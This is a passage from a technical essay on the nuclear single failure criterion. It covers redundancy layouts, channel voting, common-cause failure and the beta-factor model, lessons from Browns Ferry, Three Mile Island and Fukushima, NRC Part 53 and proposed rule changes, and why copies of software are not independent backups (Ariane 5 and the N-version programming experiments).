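The EUR require designers to prevent unwanted automatic actions, for example with interlocks and priority rules between signals. Some of these measures could also stop a mistaken command, but the single failure analysis does not test whether they do. US instructions for reactor safety reports go further on one point and call for the applicant to analyse any single failure or operator error that moves a manually controlled electric valve to a position that could impair emergency core cooling.

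### Where the analyst draws the boundary

Whether a design passes can depend on how much equipment the analyst treats as one unit. The IAEA's "safety group" and the EUR's similar "assembly of equipment" both include every system that contributes to the function after a given event. A system without redundancy of its own can therefore be acceptable if another system can do the same job. If the function needs several systems together, the analyst assumes that one component fails at a time, taking each system in turn.

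In 1981 Ray Gallucci, an engineer at the Battelle research organisation, examined this issue in reports sent to the NRC (listed in Widrig, 1981). He used the two shutdown systems of Browns Ferry Unit 3, the control rods and a neutron-absorbing liquid, as his example. In his simplified model, any of four single component failures could disable the control rod system, but none could disable the liquid system. An analyst would therefore find a violation when considering the control rods alone but not when considering both systems together, because the liquid could still stop the chain reaction. Gallucci intended the example to demonstrate a method and warned against drawing conclusions about the real plant.

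He also described a weakness that remains when the analyst examines each system separately. Suppose system A has halves A1 and A2, system B has halves B1 and B2, and any half can perform the function alone. A single fault that disables A1 and A2 violates the criterion for system A. If the fault disables A1 and B1 instead, both systems still meet the criterion because they still work, but each has lost its spare half. Gallucci proposed a stricter test to flag any fault that removes redundancy at some level.

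Canadian designers traditionally provided redundancy at the level of the whole function. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)*, by Nie, Stretch and colleagues, reports that the designers used two sets of systems for each essential function to meet a probabilistic goal, and added redundancy within special safety systems such as emergency core cooling.

The analyst must also decide whether to assume that the public electricity supply is available. The EUR combine the event and the single failure with a loss of outside power wherever that makes the outcome worse, and assume that the event comes first. At the vessel, a power cut stops the heater, which helps, but leaves the emergency pumps dependent on their own supplies, so the analyst has to examine the accident both with and without outside power. For the more frequent accidents, the EUR allow the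 designer to meet the looser limits that apply to rare ones if the combination is improbable enough. They may also let the designer leave out the single failure for very rare events such as an aircraft crash.

### Maintenance and the second spare

While pump A is in the workshop, the vessel cannot tolerate the failure of pump B, so the owner needs either a strict time limit on the repair or a third train.

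An older IAEA manual, *Application of the Single Failure Criteria*, permits both solutions. If a further failure during maintenance would defeat the function, the work may last only a relatively short time, after which operators must put the plant in a safe state. Longer work is acceptable if the function could survive a further failure or another system can take over, but the manual still calls for a reasonable time limit. Basic and Vrbanic described the manual in 2015 as outdated, though the IAEA had not replaced it.

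N is the number of trains a function needs. An N+1 design has one spare train. An N+2 design has two, so that one train can be under repair when another fails. The table gives the remaining capacity of four common layouts, where 100% is exactly what the function needs.

| Layout | Everything working | After one failure | After one failure, with another train in maintenance | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
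| 2 × 100% | 200% | 100% | 0% | N+1 |
| 3 × 50% | 150% | 100% | 50% | N+1 |
| 3 × 100% | 300% | 200% | 100% | N+2 |
| 4 × 50% | 200% | 150% | 100% | N+2 |

Four half-size trains can tolerate two losses, as three full-size trains can. They need a third less installed capacity but have more pumps and valves to maintain. Among the N+1 designs, three half-size trains still deliver half the required flow after two losses. That is not enough to pass, but it might slow the heating and give the operator more time.

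The table assumes that the accident leaves every train intact. If the initiating event is a break in one train's delivery pipe, that train's water spills out before it reaches the vessel. With a second train in maintenance and a third failed, the 3 × 100% layout has no trains left and the 4 × 50% layout has half the capacity it needs. This is why step 3 has to come before the counting.

Countries differ in how they handle maintenance. In the United States, each reactor's licence includes technical specifications that limit how long equipment may be out of service. An NRC task group acknowledged in 1983 that these limits rested on engineering judgement. Since the mid-1980s, the agency has approved changes to them based partly on probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely different accidents are. Finland requires its most important safety functions to survive a single failure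 while another component is out for maintenance. German rules also assume a single failure during maintenance, and many German pressurised-water reactors had four emergency cooling trains, each with half the required capacity.

The EUR let the owner omit the single failure from the analysis during maintenance if the owner shows that the accident and the loss of the function are sufficiently unlikely to coincide. According to a comment in the text, some countries require N+2 instead. Basic and Vrbanic report that revision D drew on experience with the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland, so it includes some Finnish licensing practice.

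An extra train also lets the plant keep running through a long repair. The IAEA manual treats the decision to add one as partly economic, a trade-off between the cost of the train and the savings from fewer shutdowns. Some owners duplicate only the pumps and valves, which need the most maintenance, and leave the pipes as they are.

### Voting between channels

Trains fail by doing too little, but a protection channel can either fail to signal a high temperature or signal one that does not exist. Voting among channels reduces both risks, and the number of channels determines the balance between them.

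The vessel uses two-out-of-three voting, so two silent channels block a trip and two false readings cause one. With a fourth thermometer and two-out-of-four voting, it takes three silent channels to block a trip, while two false readings still cause one. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of staying silent when needed and, at any given moment, a 1% chance of reading falsely high, and that the channels fail independently. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails:

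- Two-out-of-three voting misses a trip with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is roughly 3*p*² because three different pairs of channels could be silent.
- Two-out-of-four voting misses a trip with probability 4*p*³ − 3*p*⁴, or roughly 4*p*³, because there are four possible groups of three.
- The chance of a false trip rises from roughly 3*p*² to 6*p*², because four channels form six pairs.

| Arrangement | Silent channels that block a trip | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
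|---|---|---|---|
| Two out of three | 2 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Two out of four | 3 | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Two out of three, one channel removed | 1 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two out of four, one channel removed | 2 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

The fourth channel makes a missed trip about 75 times less likely and a false trip about twice as likely. It is especially useful during maintenance, because when a technician removes one of the four channels, the remaining three work as a two-out-of-three system and can still tolerate a silent channel. WENRA, like the 1971 US criteria, requires the minimum redundancy to remain while a channel is out of service, and a fourth channel is a simple way to comply.

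With only three channels, the technician can instead set the removed channel to "high", so that one more high reading triggers a trip. The chance of a missed trip then falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a false trip rises to about 2 in 100. In every arrangement, the analyst must also examine the part that counts the votes. If all the channels feed a single relay, its failure can block the trip no matter how many thermometers there are.

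### The dispute over NuScale's valve

In 2019 the NRC had to decide whether the criterion applied to a new type of valve. NuScale Power, a US developer of small reactors, had applied for approval of a design with five main emergency cooling valves on the reactor vessel. When the valves open, steam escapes into the surrounding containment vessel and condenses, and the water flows back to cool the fuel.

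Pressure in a small chamber keeps each main valve shut until a trip valve opens and releases that pressure. The release path also contains an "inadvertent actuation block" valve. If the trip valve opens while the reactor is still at high pressure, the block valve must close rapidly to keep the main valve from opening too early. Once the pressure has fallen, the block valve reopens and lets the main valve open. Electricity holds the trip valves closed, but the supply is not safety-grade, so the accident analysis assumes that it fails. All the block valves must then act at once.

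The most demanding case in NuScale's analysis began with one main valve opening by mistake at high pressure. The other four block valves had to close, and NuScale assumed that all four would. If one stayed open, two main valves would be open and the reactor would lose coolant faster. According to Doane, the staff's calculations indicated that the fuel might exceed its thermal limits and that the peak pressure in the containment would rise. NuScale replied that the core would not be damaged, based on the definition of core damage in its risk assessment, which allows more harm to the fuel than the limits for this type of event do.

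In a December 2018 letter to the commissioners, which the NRC (2019) later released, NuScale argued that the block valve closed in a similar way to a simple check valve, so its failure should count as passive. NuScale read the 1977 paper as allowing a comparison of the valve's design and function with those of accepted components instead of reliability data. It also argued that the large pressure difference across the valve made it inherently reliable, and cited relief valves at other reactors that the NRC had exempted from the criterion or treated as passive.

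The staff considered the valve active. It had no operating history and had undergone only limited testing. It had to close quickly and seal fully on the first attempt, in hot borated water that might flash into steam, and its own spring resisted the pressure that NuScale was relying on. The relief valves were poor comparisons because they did different jobs and had long service records or extensive testing. The staff also rejected the idea that complying with engineering codes was enough, arguing that if it were, emergency cooling systems would not need redundant pumps either.

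The staff offered the commissioners three options. NuScale could try to show that the valve was reliable and that power failures requiring it to work would be rare. The commissioners could confirm that the criterion applied, leaving NuScale to redo its analysis, change the design or seek an exemption. Or they could grant the exception. The staff recommended the first two. They conceded that the existing policy was ambiguous in places, and that NuScale's reported risk figures would probably meet the agency's safety goals even with the exception.

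On 2 July 2019 the commissioners told the staff to review the accident analysis without assuming that a block valve fails to close. NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses*, a chapter of the final safety evaluation, quotes their two reasons: consistency with the safety goals and with the agency's policy on using risk information. Neither reason depends on the valve being passive, and the evaluation still describes it as an active component. Nor does either address the staff's objection that nobody had operating experience with the valve. The staff continued to assume that a main valve could fail to open, and concluded that the NRC has some discretion to decide, case by case, when the criterion applies.

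## Failures that defeat redundancy, and the case for replacing the rule

The commissioners excused NuScale's valve from the criterion partly because the estimated risk was low. Risk calculations can also show that a plant that passes the single failure analysis still has a real chance of losing all its redundant trains together. Accidents have revealed several ways this can happen. NRC staff and their advisers have debated since the 1970s whether to add to the rule, relax it or replace it. In 2026 the agency adopted an optional licensing route that does not use it.

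### How much a second train helps

The heated vessel's two emergency pumps each fail on one demand in 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on only one demand in 10,000, but two pumps in the same building are never fully independent. A technician may pack both with the wrong grease on the same afternoon, or both water tanks may freeze on the same night. The single failure analysis generally does not cover a mistake that someone has already made in both pumps.

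Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. Let *p* be the chance that one pump fails on demand, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting every pump. The chance *P* that both pumps fail is then:

*P* = ((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

The first term is the chance that the pumps fail separately, and the second is the chance that a shared cause stops both. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001, so the total is about 0.0011. This is 11 times the figure for independent pumps, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. If the vessel needs emergency cooling once in ten years, the cooling fails when needed about once in 9,000 years, instead of once in 100,000 with independent pumps.

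More pumps of the same kind hardly change the result:

| Identical pumps, any one of which is enough | No shared causes | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With β at 0.1, a third pump lowers the chance of losing cooling by about 7%, and a fourth lowers it by less than 0.1%. Replacing one pump with a different type helps far more, even if the new pump is less reliable. Suppose the owner replaces pump B with a diesel pump that fails twice as often but shares no failure causes with pump A. Both then fail on one demand in 5,000, about a fifth as often as the identical pair. In practice, even these two pumps would share something, such as the room or the maintenance crew.

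### Where values of β come from

US reactor records from the 1970s and 1980s gave an average β of roughly 10%, with values for particular components from about 3% to about 20%. The industrial standard IEC 61508 instead has the designer score features such as physical separation, diversity and staff training on a checklist. The score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic units, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. These values are structured judgements, because few owners have enough failures of their own to measure β directly.

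In February 1983, at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, an automatic shutdown signal failed to open the two breakers that cut power to the reactor's control rods. Both were the same model, and the same type of poorly maintained device had stuck in each. An operator shut the reactor down by hand less than a minute later. The manual switch worked because it also energised a second coil in each breaker, a small element of diversity that the automatic signal did not use.

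The model crudely assumes that every shared cause disables all the pumps. Real shared causes sometimes disable only two pumps out of four, so a third or fourth pump can be worth more than the table above shows. Analysts who need to distinguish these cases use models with separate parameters for two, three and four simultaneous failures, but they then have even less data for each parameter.

Because β is a fixed share of *p*, the model also predicts that anything that makes a pump more reliable reduces shared failures in proportion. But better bearings might halve the random failures without preventing any caused by the wrong grease. The true β would then be higher, and an analyst who kept the old value would underestimate shared failures. Analysts normally apply β to a group of similar components, so a fire that destroys a pump, a valve and a thermometer cable together needs a separate analysis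 based on where each item is in the building.

### Three accidents

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), a letter to the NRC's chairman, lists problems that redundant design alone may not handle. They include common-cause failures, multiple independent failures, the loss of support systems such as power, damage to equipment located close together, and multiple human errors. The accidents at Browns Ferry, Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi involved most of these.

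On 22 March 1975, workers at Browns Ferry were sealing air leaks where cables passed through a wall. One of them used a candle to look for draughts, and the flame set fire to the foam sealant. The fire spread along the cables for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600. Units 1 and 2 were at full power. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling because cables for supposedly separate systems ran through the area that burned. Operators kept the fuel under water with pumps that were not part of the emergency systems, and the core was not damaged.

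Under the 1971 definition, an analyst could have treated the whole fire as one failure, but those who checked the plant had not applied the criterion to a fire in that location. The NRC later adopted detailed fire rules on the distances and barriers between redundant cables.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the redundant emergency cooling worked. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that normally fed Unit 2's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A lamp on the control panel went out when the controls signalled the valve to close, so the operators believed the valve was shut.

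Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water. The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, fill completely. They saw that its level was high and sharply reduced the emergency flow within about five minutes. The high level was misleading because water was entering the tank while the reactor itself was losing coolant. Coolant kept escaping through the relief valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

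Staff had also left two valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked every train of the backup water supply to the steam generators. Operators found and opened them after eight minutes. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that this delay had little effect on the outcome, but the error was a common-cause failure because it disabled several trains at once. A single failure analysis that excludes operator errors, as the European utilities' specification does, would leave out both this error and the decision to reduce the cooling.

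At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the shared cause of failure came from outside the plant. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded ground 10 metres above sea level. The owner's most recent assessment had assumed a wave of about 6 metres. The water disabled all but one of the working diesel generators, seawater pumps, switchgear and many of the batteries. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the following days.

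Two of the lost generators were air-cooled and stood in a building the water did not reach. This gave them some diversity and separation from the others, which needed seawater for cooling. But they could not deliver power because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. The surviving generator, also air-cooled, was at Unit 6, and operators used it to cool Units 5 and 6. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires on-site power, including the batteries, to tolerate a single failure. A plant can meet that requirement for ordinary faults and still lose the whole supply to a flood larger than the one in its safety analysis.

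The NRC has usually responded to such weaknesses by adding another requirement. After Three Mile Island, according to the committee's 2005 letter, the agency required pressurised-water reactors to have a more dependable backup water supply for the steam generators. It adopted one rule for accidents in which the reactor does not shut down on demand and another for the loss of all alternating-current power, known as station blackout. Both rules go beyond the single failure criterion because they cover the loss of a whole redundant function. After Fukushima, the NRC also ordered US plants to keep portable equipment for cooling the fuel during a prolonged loss of power.

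### The dispute over the rule

Critics object first that the criterion ignores likelihood. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) treats this as the defining feature of any deterministic regulation. At the vessel, an analyst would give the same weight to a pump that fails once in 100 starts as to a valve that fails once in a million. The analyst would also consider only single failures, although two pumps failing together may be far more likely than the valve failing alone.

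The rule can also require equipment that adds little safety. NRC staff tested this by changing the redundancy of different systems in computer models of plant risk and recalculating the frequency of core damage. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the effect of redundancy varied between systems by a factor of about 100. Removing some redundancy greatly increased the frequency of core damage, but in other cases the change made almost no difference. The committee added that the single failure requirement sometimes draws attention to very rare accidents with little effect on overall risk.

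However, the committee credited the criterion with producing generally robust designs, because the search for the worst single failure forces designers to study their plants systematically. The search needs no failure data, and an inspector can follow it on a drawing. It takes specialists to check the records and assumptions behind a probability.

Failure data are especially scarce for very reliable equipment. Suppose the vessel's owner proposes to replace both pumps with a single pump that fails once in 10,000 starts. To show this with 95% confidence, the owner would need about 30,000 consecutive successful test starts. At one test a month, that would take 2,500 years. The owner of two ordinary pumps needs to show only that each fails no more than once in 100 starts, which takes about 300 consecutive successful starts, or 25 years of monthly tests on one pump. Owners can shorten this by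 pooling records from many plants, but a new design has no such records. NRC staff faced this problem with NuScale's valve.

The beta-factor calculation supports critics of the criterion, because two designs that both pass it can differ tenfold in how often they fail. But it also weakens their case for replacing the criterion with a risk calculation, because the result depends mainly on β, one of the least certain numbers involved. The owner of the two pumps could establish each pump's failure rate over 25 years without seeing a shared failure. A risk calculation improves on the criterion only if the analyst has identified the relevant shared causes, and at Fukushima the plant owner's estimate of the worst tsunami was wrong.

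Risk analysis gave an early warning of the type of accident that occurred at Three Mile Island. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full probabilistic study of US reactors, identified small leaks and human error as large contributors to risk when regulators were paying most attention to the sudden rupture of the largest pipe. The case for combining risk analysis with the single failure criterion is therefore stronger than the case for using either alone, and most of the disagreement since has been about which should decide when they conflict.

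### Attempts to find an alternative

The NRC relied on SECY-77-439, a staff paper to the commissioners, for passive failures and check valves. The paper came two years after the Reactor Safety Study and left the single failure criterion in place.

In March 2003 the commissioners asked the staff to consider a wider change to the criterion. Their request concerned emergency core cooling, but the staff extended the work to all of a plant's safety functions. In June 2005 the advisory committee reviewed the draft, which contained four options.

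The baseline option was to keep changing the requirement one issue at a time, as the NRC was already doing for the largest pipe breaks and for the assumption that grid power fails during a loss of coolant. This directed effort to the most important issues but would not produce a consistent set of rules.

Alternative 1 would have used accident frequencies to decide which failures the designer must assume. An analyst would calculate the frequency of a whole sequence, which is the initiating event and every failure that follows it. At the vessel, if the heater faults once in ten years and both pumps then fail on one demand in 925, the sequence occurs about once in 9,000 years. That could be frequent enough to add to the required analysis, even though it involves two failed pumps. If a pipe bursts once in 10,000 years and a valve then fails on one demand in 10,000, the sequence occurs once in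 100 million years, and the owner could leave it out. The owner would also have to show that all the omitted sequences together were rare, because many small risks can add up to a large risk.

Alternative 2 would have sorted a plant's systems by importance to safety and relaxed redundancy requirements for the least important. The NRC already had a similar sorting process for other requirements, which the staff could have expanded.

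Alternative 3 would have replaced the count of failures with reliability targets for each safety function. A function that a plant needs often would require more redundancy and diversity than one it almost never needs. Of the four alternatives, it comes closest to regulating what redundancy is supposed to achieve, but it is hard to enforce. If the vessel's owner promises that a pump will fail no more than once in 100 starts and it fails twice in the first 50, the pump may be worse than promised or the owner may have been unlucky. The committee noted that the NRC would need a way to define noncompliance with such a target.

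The committee agreed with the staff that choosing an alternative was "premature". The technical work was preliminary, the alternatives overlapped, and the staff had not heard enough from the industry and others to know whether the benefits would justify the cost. The NRC released the paper in August 2005 as SECY-05-0138, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion*. A year later, the NRC issued a notice that made the work part of a plan for new, optional reactor regulations, to be called Part 53, that would apply to any technology.

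### Part 53

The NRC completed Part 53 two decades later, after Congress ordered it to write a licensing framework that did not depend on reactor type. The final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), appeared on 30 March and took effect on 29 April. Companies can choose it instead of the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52.

The NRC's preliminary text for Part 53 gave applicants the option of a track for traditional methods, including the single failure criterion. Edits to the draft rule later removed this track, known as Framework B, so that Part 53 would have only one framework. The editor recommended moving the usable parts of Framework B into later revisions of Parts 50 and 52.

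Under the final rule, the criterion "is not a requirement". NRC's *Part 53*, the agency's guide to the rule, explains that the criterion covers the loss of a component but does not explicitly account for how much that component matters to risk or to the overall safety case. The agency relies instead on risk evaluations, defence in depth and monitoring of the plant's performance. Applicants can use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation or a combination.

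Defence in depth keeps some of the old rule's purpose. Part 53 of the US federal regulations defines it as at least two independent and redundant layers of defence, so that the plant never depends exclusively on one layer, "no matter how robust". Section 53.250, *Defense in depth*, applies this to the safety analysis, which may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, one human action or one programme of controls to deal with the range of events other than design-basis accidents. Part 53 keeps a deterministic analysis for design-basis accidents, the postulated accidents that designers use to set requirements for safety equipment.

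A layer is larger than a component, so the two rules can give different answers. Suppose the vessel has one emergency pump and a tank that can flood the vessel by gravity. Taken alone, the pumped cooling would violate the single failure criterion. Under Part 53, the owner could present the pump and the tank as two layers and argue from the calculated risk that together they are enough. The older rule could give a similar result if an analyst counted both systems as one safety group, but the owner would still have to show that the function survives the failure of each component in turn, which Part 53 does not require.

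For those other events, section 53.220 of the eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, also requires equipment, staff and programmes to maintain the necessary reliability. Part 53 therefore resembles Alternative 3 in its emphasis on reliability. The Breakthrough Institute, which advocates nuclear energy, says in *Part 53* that the rule still lacks a single, clear standard of acceptable safety. The institute says this gives applicants both flexibility and uncertainty. The lack of one fixed threshold also makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

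### The proposal to loosen Appendix A

Most operating US reactors hold licences under Part 50, whose Appendix A contains the general design criteria. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. As Power Magazine reported, the agency responded in July 2026 with a proposal that bundles 17 measures. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let an applicant depart from a general design criterion by identifying and justifying the departure in its licence application. The applicant would no longer need a separate exemption.

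The NRC describes this as a clarification that would not change how it reviews the justification. The proposal would also add two sections, 50.220 and 52.220, that would let companies propose risk-based or performance-based alternatives to many other fixed requirements. A developer with a component like NuScale's block valve could then argue its case within the ordinary application, though the staff would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

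The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal at a high level in its letter of 24 July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It noted that designs would still need adequate defence in depth and safety margins, but warned that removing fixed requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities. It also warned that the changes were so broad and fast that they could contradict one another.

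Draft guidance accompanying the proposal treats compliance with Part 50 as enough to provide defence in depth. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, since Part 50 grew out of experience with them and includes the later rules on station blackout and failed shutdowns. It doubted that compliance would be enough for new designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history, and suggested that their developers might need a separate assessment.

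The same guidance would sort accidents by the frequency of the initiating event. Events that occur at least once in 10,000 years of reactor operation would receive the traditional, cautious analysis. Those that occur between once in 10,000 and once in a million years would receive a more realistic one, and the NRC would generally not require analysis of rarer events. The committee pointed out that an existing method for advanced reactors instead uses the frequency of the whole sequence. If an initiating event occurs once in 1,000 years and two trains must then respond, the event belongs in the first group. The sequence in which both trains fail occurs about once in a million years if β is 0.1, but only once in ten million if the analyst assumes independent failures. Under the sequence-based method, underestimating β could therefore remove an accident from the analysis.

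Case-by-case justification also depends on experienced reviewers. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had been losing its most senior people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

### The law as of October 2026

The proposal to change Appendix A had not become law by early October 2026, so the criteria that the Atomic Energy Commission adopted in 1971 still apply, including the definition of a single failure. According to FedScoop, the NRC called a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, its first major change to reactor regulations since the president's order.

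A company that wants to build a water-cooled reactor under Part 50 or 52 must design its protection system, emergency cooling and on-site power to work despite a single failure, or obtain an exemption. For other types of reactor under those parts, these requirements are guidance. A company that chooses Part 53 does not have to meet the single failure criterion, but it must justify its design through risk evaluation and cannot base its safety analysis on one layer of defence. Existing plants must still meet the requirements in their licences and the later rules on fire, station blackout and failed shutdowns that apply to them.

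## Why copies of software do not count as independent backups

Two identical computers easily pass a single failure analysis, because if a chip burns out in one, the other keeps working. But they run the same program, and a mistake in it can stop both at once. Engineers have tried to prevent this by having separate teams write different programs for the same job. This helps, but the programs still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Since 1993, US nuclear policy has required designers to plan for every copy of a program failing at once, and a 2023 revision gave them more ways to do so.

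### One program on several machines

Software faults come from design, not wear. Two computers running the same program from the same starting state on the same input produce the same output, right or wrong. The β of the beta-factor model is therefore close to 1 for such faults.

In practice the inputs differ a little, because each computer usually has its own sensors. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp call this data diversity in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (2023). It helps when only a rare, exact value triggers the fault, since one of the heated vessel's thermometers may read 97.31 °C while another reads 97.32 °C. The three logic units that discard any fast-rising reading would still fail together, because all three thermometers show the same rise.

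Ashmore and colleagues collected several cases of redundant computers failing together. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as the aircraft touched down in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and used the manual brakes to stop about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Airlines had flown more than 8.7 million flight cycles with that software without seeing the problem. At NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK, a dormant fault shut down a main server. The standby server ran the same software and shut down too, disrupting up to 1,900 flights.

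### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the rocket's main computer would switch to if the active unit failed.

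The units' program, almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4, included a routine for aligning the sensors on the launch pad. Its results were useless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running into the flight so that engineers could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Engineers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature.

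The failure then unfolded in this order:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the alignment routine calculated a much larger value for a quantity called horizontal bias.
2. The program tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Nothing in the code handled an oversized value, so the conversion caused an error.
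3. The backup unit reported a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error.
4. The active unit did the same in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later.
5. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.
6. The rocket veered until the air forces tore off its boosters, which triggered its self-destruct system.

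This design would have passed a single failure analysis, because either unit could have guided the rocket if a chip in the other had broken. Shutting down after an error is reasonable when the cause is a random hardware fault and the backup is working. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the shutdown rule to a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. In this case, the rule switched off two units whose hardware was working.

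Engineers had looked for errors of this type and identified seven variables that could cause one, but they protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left horizontal bias unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that they had checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the error, but nobody ran one. Simulations of the complete flight used software models in place of both units.

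The failed routine had no purpose in flight, so even without a different backup, the units could probably have ignored the error and continued to measure the rocket's orientation. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include switching the routine off at lift-off and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. The board also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best current methods show it is correct.

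### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, is an attempt to give software the kind of redundancy that works for hardware. Separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs and selects the majority result. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate, conjectured that teams working independently would rarely make errors that coincided.

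Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in the statistical sense. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide whether to launch a missile, a task that involved 241 yes-or-no conditions. Each program had to handle 200 typical inputs correctly before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran every program on a million inputs generated to resemble a lifetime of real use.

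The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and the worst failed on 9 in 1,000. But the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

If three versions failed independently, each with a probability *p* of 0.0007 per input, two-out-of-three voting would fail at a rate of roughly 3*p*², or about 1.5 failures per million inputs. Groups of three real versions failed on about 40 per million. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17 compared with a single version, whereas independence would have reduced them by a factor of nearly 500. In beta-factor terms, this is like a β of 5% or 6%, which is much lower than for identical copies but well above zero.

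A later NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The table gives failures per million inputs. Its last row assumes every version has the average failure rate.

| | Knight and Leveson | NASA study |
|---|---|---|
| Versions written | 27 | 20 |
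| Inputs | 1,000,000 | 921,000 |
| Failures of an average single version | 700 | 6,000 |
| Failures of three versions voting | 40 | 200 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 1.5 | about 110 |

The NASA programs failed more often, but their votes failed only twice as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently. One explanation is that unreliable programs often fail together by chance, so shared causes account for a smaller part of their joint failures. Two experiments cannot establish a trend, but according to Ashmore and colleagues, a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website also found that extra versions bring less benefit as the individual versions become more reliable. Diversity may therefore help least in safety-critical programs, which are supposed to be very reliable.

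### Why separate programmers fail together

Programs can fail together even when their programmers made different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs, but the same kind of input triggered them.

Suppose two programmers who have never met write separate software for the vessel's logic units. Of every 100 readings, 99 are easy, and both programs handle them correctly. The remaining one comes during a sudden change, and each program has a one-in-ten chance of mishandling it. Each program therefore fails on one reading in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives a predicted joint failure rate of one in a million. But both programs fail on one difficult reading in 100, which is one reading in 10,000 overall,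 or 100 times the predicted rate.

The general result is short. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two versions both fail is:

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the figure for independent failures. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely in a real task.

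### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They said that the programmers were students working alone on a class project, with no required development method, and that 200 acceptance inputs were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance check, and that the finished versions failed much less often than those in UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

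The critics also objected that the task was too small, with a specification of six pages, while a later UCLA study used 64 pages and programs of at least 1,250 lines. The reply was that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less freedom to differ, and that both tasks were small by industrial standards. The UCLA researchers reported few identical faults, but they had not published failure rates or tested for independence. Counting identical faults is also the wrong test, because different faults can defeat a vote if they cause failures on the same input.

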